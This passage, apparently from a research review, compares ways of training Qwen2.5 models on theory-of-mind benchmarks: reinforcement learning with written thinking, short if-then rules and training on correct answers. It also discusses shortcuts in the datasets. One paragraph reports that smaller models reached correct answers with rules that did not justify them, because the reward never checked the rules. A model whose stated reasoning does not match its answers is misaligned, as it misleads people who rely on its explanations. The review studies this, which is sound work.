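Zhong and colleagues got better results from training on OpenToM, in which they had found no such shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written thinking raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 78.7% for reinforcement learning without thinking and 83.1% for training on correct answers. The lead over training on correct answers was largest on second-order questions and questions about characters' attitudes, while the two methods scored the same on first-order questions.

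The 10-point gap between reinforcement learning with and without thinking probably overstates the benefit of thinking. More than half of the gap comes from attitude questions, one of seven question types. Without thinking, reinforcement learning left the model's score on attitude questions at 36%, where it had started, while training on correct answers raised it to 65%. The model can therefore learn to answer many more of these questions without written reasoning, but reinforcement learning failed to teach it to do so.

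The model trained with thinking also improved on tests it hadn't trained on. It gained about 3 points on ToMATO, reaching 70.4%, and 9 points on ExploreToM, reaching 71.0%. Sarangi and Salam used the same base model, so the training data may explain why they found no transfer. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in all three of the datasets that Sarangi and Salam trained on.

### Equal length, different content

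*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) came closest to holding computation equal while changing what a model writes. The researchers trained one set of Qwen2.5 models to think freely before answering and another to write a short if-then rule linking a character's belief to an action, such as "if the barista thinks the pitcher holds oat milk, the barista will make the latte with it." Across four tests, the models that wrote rules averaged 74.2% and the others 67.0%, although the rules were about half as long as the free thinking.

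Shorter reasoning might have helped on its own, so the researchers also trained models to think freely at about the length of the rules. On HiToM, these models averaged 37% across five sizes, compared with 36% for longer free thinking and 47% for rules. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered more than its length. A rule of about 30 tokens is also too short to list who saw every event, so the rules are unlikely to have helped by reducing memory load.

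But HiToM's shortcut complicates this comparison too, because the reward didn't check whether a rule was true. Rules from models with 3 billion or more parameters usually helped GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions, while rules from smaller models made it do worse. The smaller models' own scores still rose, so a model can answer correctly while giving a rule that doesn't justify the answer. The "long" free thinking averaged only 71 tokens on HiToM, so the experiment doesn't show whether such rules would beat the thousands of tokens a reasoning model can write.

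Lu and colleagues, Sarangi and Salam, and Zhong and colleagues tested transfer with questions about what characters know, think or feel. A model that got better at answering those questions might still open a negotiation by arguing instead of asking what the other person wants.
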